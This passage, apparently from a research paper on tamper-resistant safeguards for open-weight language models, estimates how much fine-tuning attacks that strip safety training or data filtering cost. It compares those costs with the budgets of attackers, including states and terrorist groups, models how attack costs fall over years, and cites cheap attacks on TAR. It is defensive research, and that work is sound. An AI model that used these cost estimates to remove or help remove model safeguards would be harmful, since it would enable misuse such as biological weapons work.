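This limit is an estimate, and A could exceed it if a model learns a subject less well at the end of training than it would have earlier, or if suppression steps like Glarou and Jaggi's make the model a worse starting point. But the limit fits Shilov and colleagues' results, where attackers needed about half as much biology text as the unprotected model had been trained on.

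Removing one subject therefore can't bring A close to T. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the recovery share even fell as models grew. To get near T, a developer would have to make the model hard to train on anything, which would also stop legitimate users from adapting it.

If tamper resistance did force attackers to carry out a large training run, it could also make them easier to detect. A government that monitored large training runs might notice the attack, whereas a fine-tuning run that lasts a few hours is very hard to see.

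### What attackers can afford

Comparing A with attackers' budgets is the most direct test of protection, but those budgets must be estimated. Tamirisa and colleagues allowed 500 steps, or about $2 of GPU time, while OpenAI's researchers assumed a seven-figure budget. For an open-source community that wants an unrestricted model, $1 million or more is a reasonable guess. For a state or a large terrorist group, 1% to 10% of T may be a more useful guess. None of these figures comes from measurements of real attackers.

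The table applies these budgets to three models, the third of which is hypothetical. At $2 per GPU-hour, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models costs about $31,000, and training Llama-3-8B costs about $4 million at the slower chip speed assumed in earlier sections.

| Attacker's budget | Model costing $31,000 | Model costing $4 million | Model costing $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 32% of T | 0.25% of T | 0.01% of T |
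| $1 million | 32 times T | 25% of T | 1% of T |
| 1% to 10% of T | $310 to $3,100 | $40,000 to $400,000 | $1 million to $10 million |

For small models, a percentage of T clearly understates what a state could spend. In a report for the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort attackers into classes by capacity. The top class covers operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, enough to train any of the models in the table many times over.

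If filtering can't raise A much above 1% of T, it can't stop a state willing to spend 10% of T. It could stop an open-source community with $1 million only if the model cost more than about $100 million to train. It could stop someone with $10,000 if the model cost more than about $1 million, provided that the attack took about 1% of the training compute. The published attacks on filtered models used much less than that, apart from those on the small Wikipedia models.

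It also matters whether attackers have to do the work once or every time they use the model. Fine-tuning is so damaging because it removes the safeguard for every later use. In the attacks on image protection that *Beyond User-Side Defenses* discusses, an attacker can clean each protected picture before editing it, but has to repeat the work for every picture and loses some quality each time. Attackers can't save each other this effort by sharing one tampered model. If a language model's safeguard could be beaten only by attacks that had to be repeated for each use, it would protect much better than the difficulty of a single attack suggests.

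### Staying expensive for three years

Nobody can recall a released model, so its safeguard also has to hold against next year's attackers. Suppose the aim is to delay misuse for three years while governments and companies put other protections in place. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor r each year, keeping it above a budget B for t years requires a cost today of

$$A_{\text{today}} > B \times r^{t}$$

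The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The table applies both rates to an attacker with $10,000, assuming the 305-million-token attack on the filtered models costs roughly $200. The last column shows how the ceiling falls for a model that costs $10 million to train today.

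| Costs fall each year by | A needed today | Multiple of $200 | Ceiling after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (hardware only) | $27,000 | 137 | $3.6 million |
| 4.2 times (hardware and methods) | $740,000 | 3,700 | $135,000 |

The $200 figure is probably too high. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 34 GPU-hours, so $200 implies a price of $5.90 per GPU-hour. That is consistent with their $476,000 pretraining contract, under which they paid at most $7 per GPU-hour, since the models they released account for about 68,000 GPU-hours. But at $2 per GPU-hour the attack would cost $68, and if the 34 hours covered all four runs, a single run would cost about $20. At $20, A would have to be about 1,400 times higher to meet even the lower threshold.

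The rates are harder to check, and the formula cubes them, which magnifies any error. If better methods only halved the required compute each year, the combined rate would be 2.8 and the higher threshold would drop from $740,000 to $220,000. Rental prices can also rise temporarily when chips are scarce, even as the chips improve.

The 4.2 rate also describes training from scratch, so it applies more clearly to the ceiling than to an attack on one release. An attacker who fine-tunes an old model benefits from better hardware but not automatically from better pretraining methods, so the lower threshold may be more accurate for fine-tuning. But attack methods can improve suddenly, as when Qi and colleagues made their attack on TAR reliable by changing the learning-rate schedule.

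No safeguard can meet these thresholds for small models. Training O'Brien and colleagues' model costs $31,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The lower threshold is 88% of that cost, and the higher one is 24 times it. If a filter can raise A to at most 1% of T, it can meet the lower threshold only for models that cost at least $2.7 million to train, and the higher one only for models that cost at least $74 million.

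Larger models cost more to attack, but how much more depends on the exponent k in the power law for recovery cost. If recovery costs $200 at 7 billion parameters, k would have to be about 2.1 for a 70-billion-parameter model to reach the lower threshold, or about 1.1 for a 700-billion-parameter model (our calculation). Estimates of k from small models ranged from 0.9 to 1.8.

None of this includes the cost of data. If an attacker had to spend $30,000 on expert help to build a dataset, that alone would pass the lower threshold today. Expert labour doesn't get cheaper as fast as chips do, so data could keep an attack expensive for longer than compute would. But this protection would last only until someone published a suitable dataset.

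A more basic objection is that compute is a small part of the cost of a weapons effort. A group that can pay for a laboratory, trained staff and materials won't give up because of a $10,000 computing bill, and those other expenses already stop many groups with less money. For a project with a $500,000 budget, raising A from $200 to $27,000 would add about 5%. The objection is weaker for cybercrime, where attackers may need little besides computers.

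### Returns on extra spending

The last standard concerns the effect of spending more. Given two versions of a defence that differ in compute, the return is an exponent:

$$e = \frac{\ln(A_2/A_1)}{\ln(D_2/D_1)}$$

An exponent e of 1 means that A grows in proportion to D. If D is the penalty on subjects close to biology, the calculated e for moving from Shilov and colleagues' weak data filter to their strict one is only about 0.03.

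Proportional returns would not be enough if A started very low. The TAR training run cost about $270, and the reliable attack on TAR cost about $4. With e at 1, raising the attack's cost to $1 million would require spending about $67 million to defend a model that cost about $4 million to train. Proportional returns are also not always necessary, since a developer who gets enough resistance from one inexpensive filter has no reason to buy more.

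D can grow more slowly than the number of simulated attack steps, at least over a short range. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, going from three steps to five made each pass through the training data take only about a third longer, because part of the work didn't depend on the number of steps. If resistance grew in proportion to the number of steps, e would be above 1 over that range. With longer simulated attacks, the fixed work would be a smaller share of the total, and the advantage would shrink.

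The best example of how to test for returns is a study of prompt attacks, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). The researchers planned their analysis before taking measurements. They trained Pythia language models of several sizes against an automated search for prompts that make them fail, then measured how much defensive compute each model needed to reach a fixed level of robustness. On the main task, which used spam messages, the compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). On two other tasks, the exponents were 0.35 and 0.40.

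All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute was proportional to their size. The defence's compute therefore fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. When the researchers left out the largest model and predicted the compute for its defence from the other models, the measured values fell within the predicted range.

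That is good news for developers worried about prompts, but we can infer little from it about tampering, because the attackers could not change the weights. Since the target was fixed, the experiment also doesn't show how much more an attacker would have to spend if the developer spent more on the same model. A comparable experiment on tampering would fix the recovery level and the search for attack settings in advance, vary D at each model size, and fine-tune every version until it recovered.
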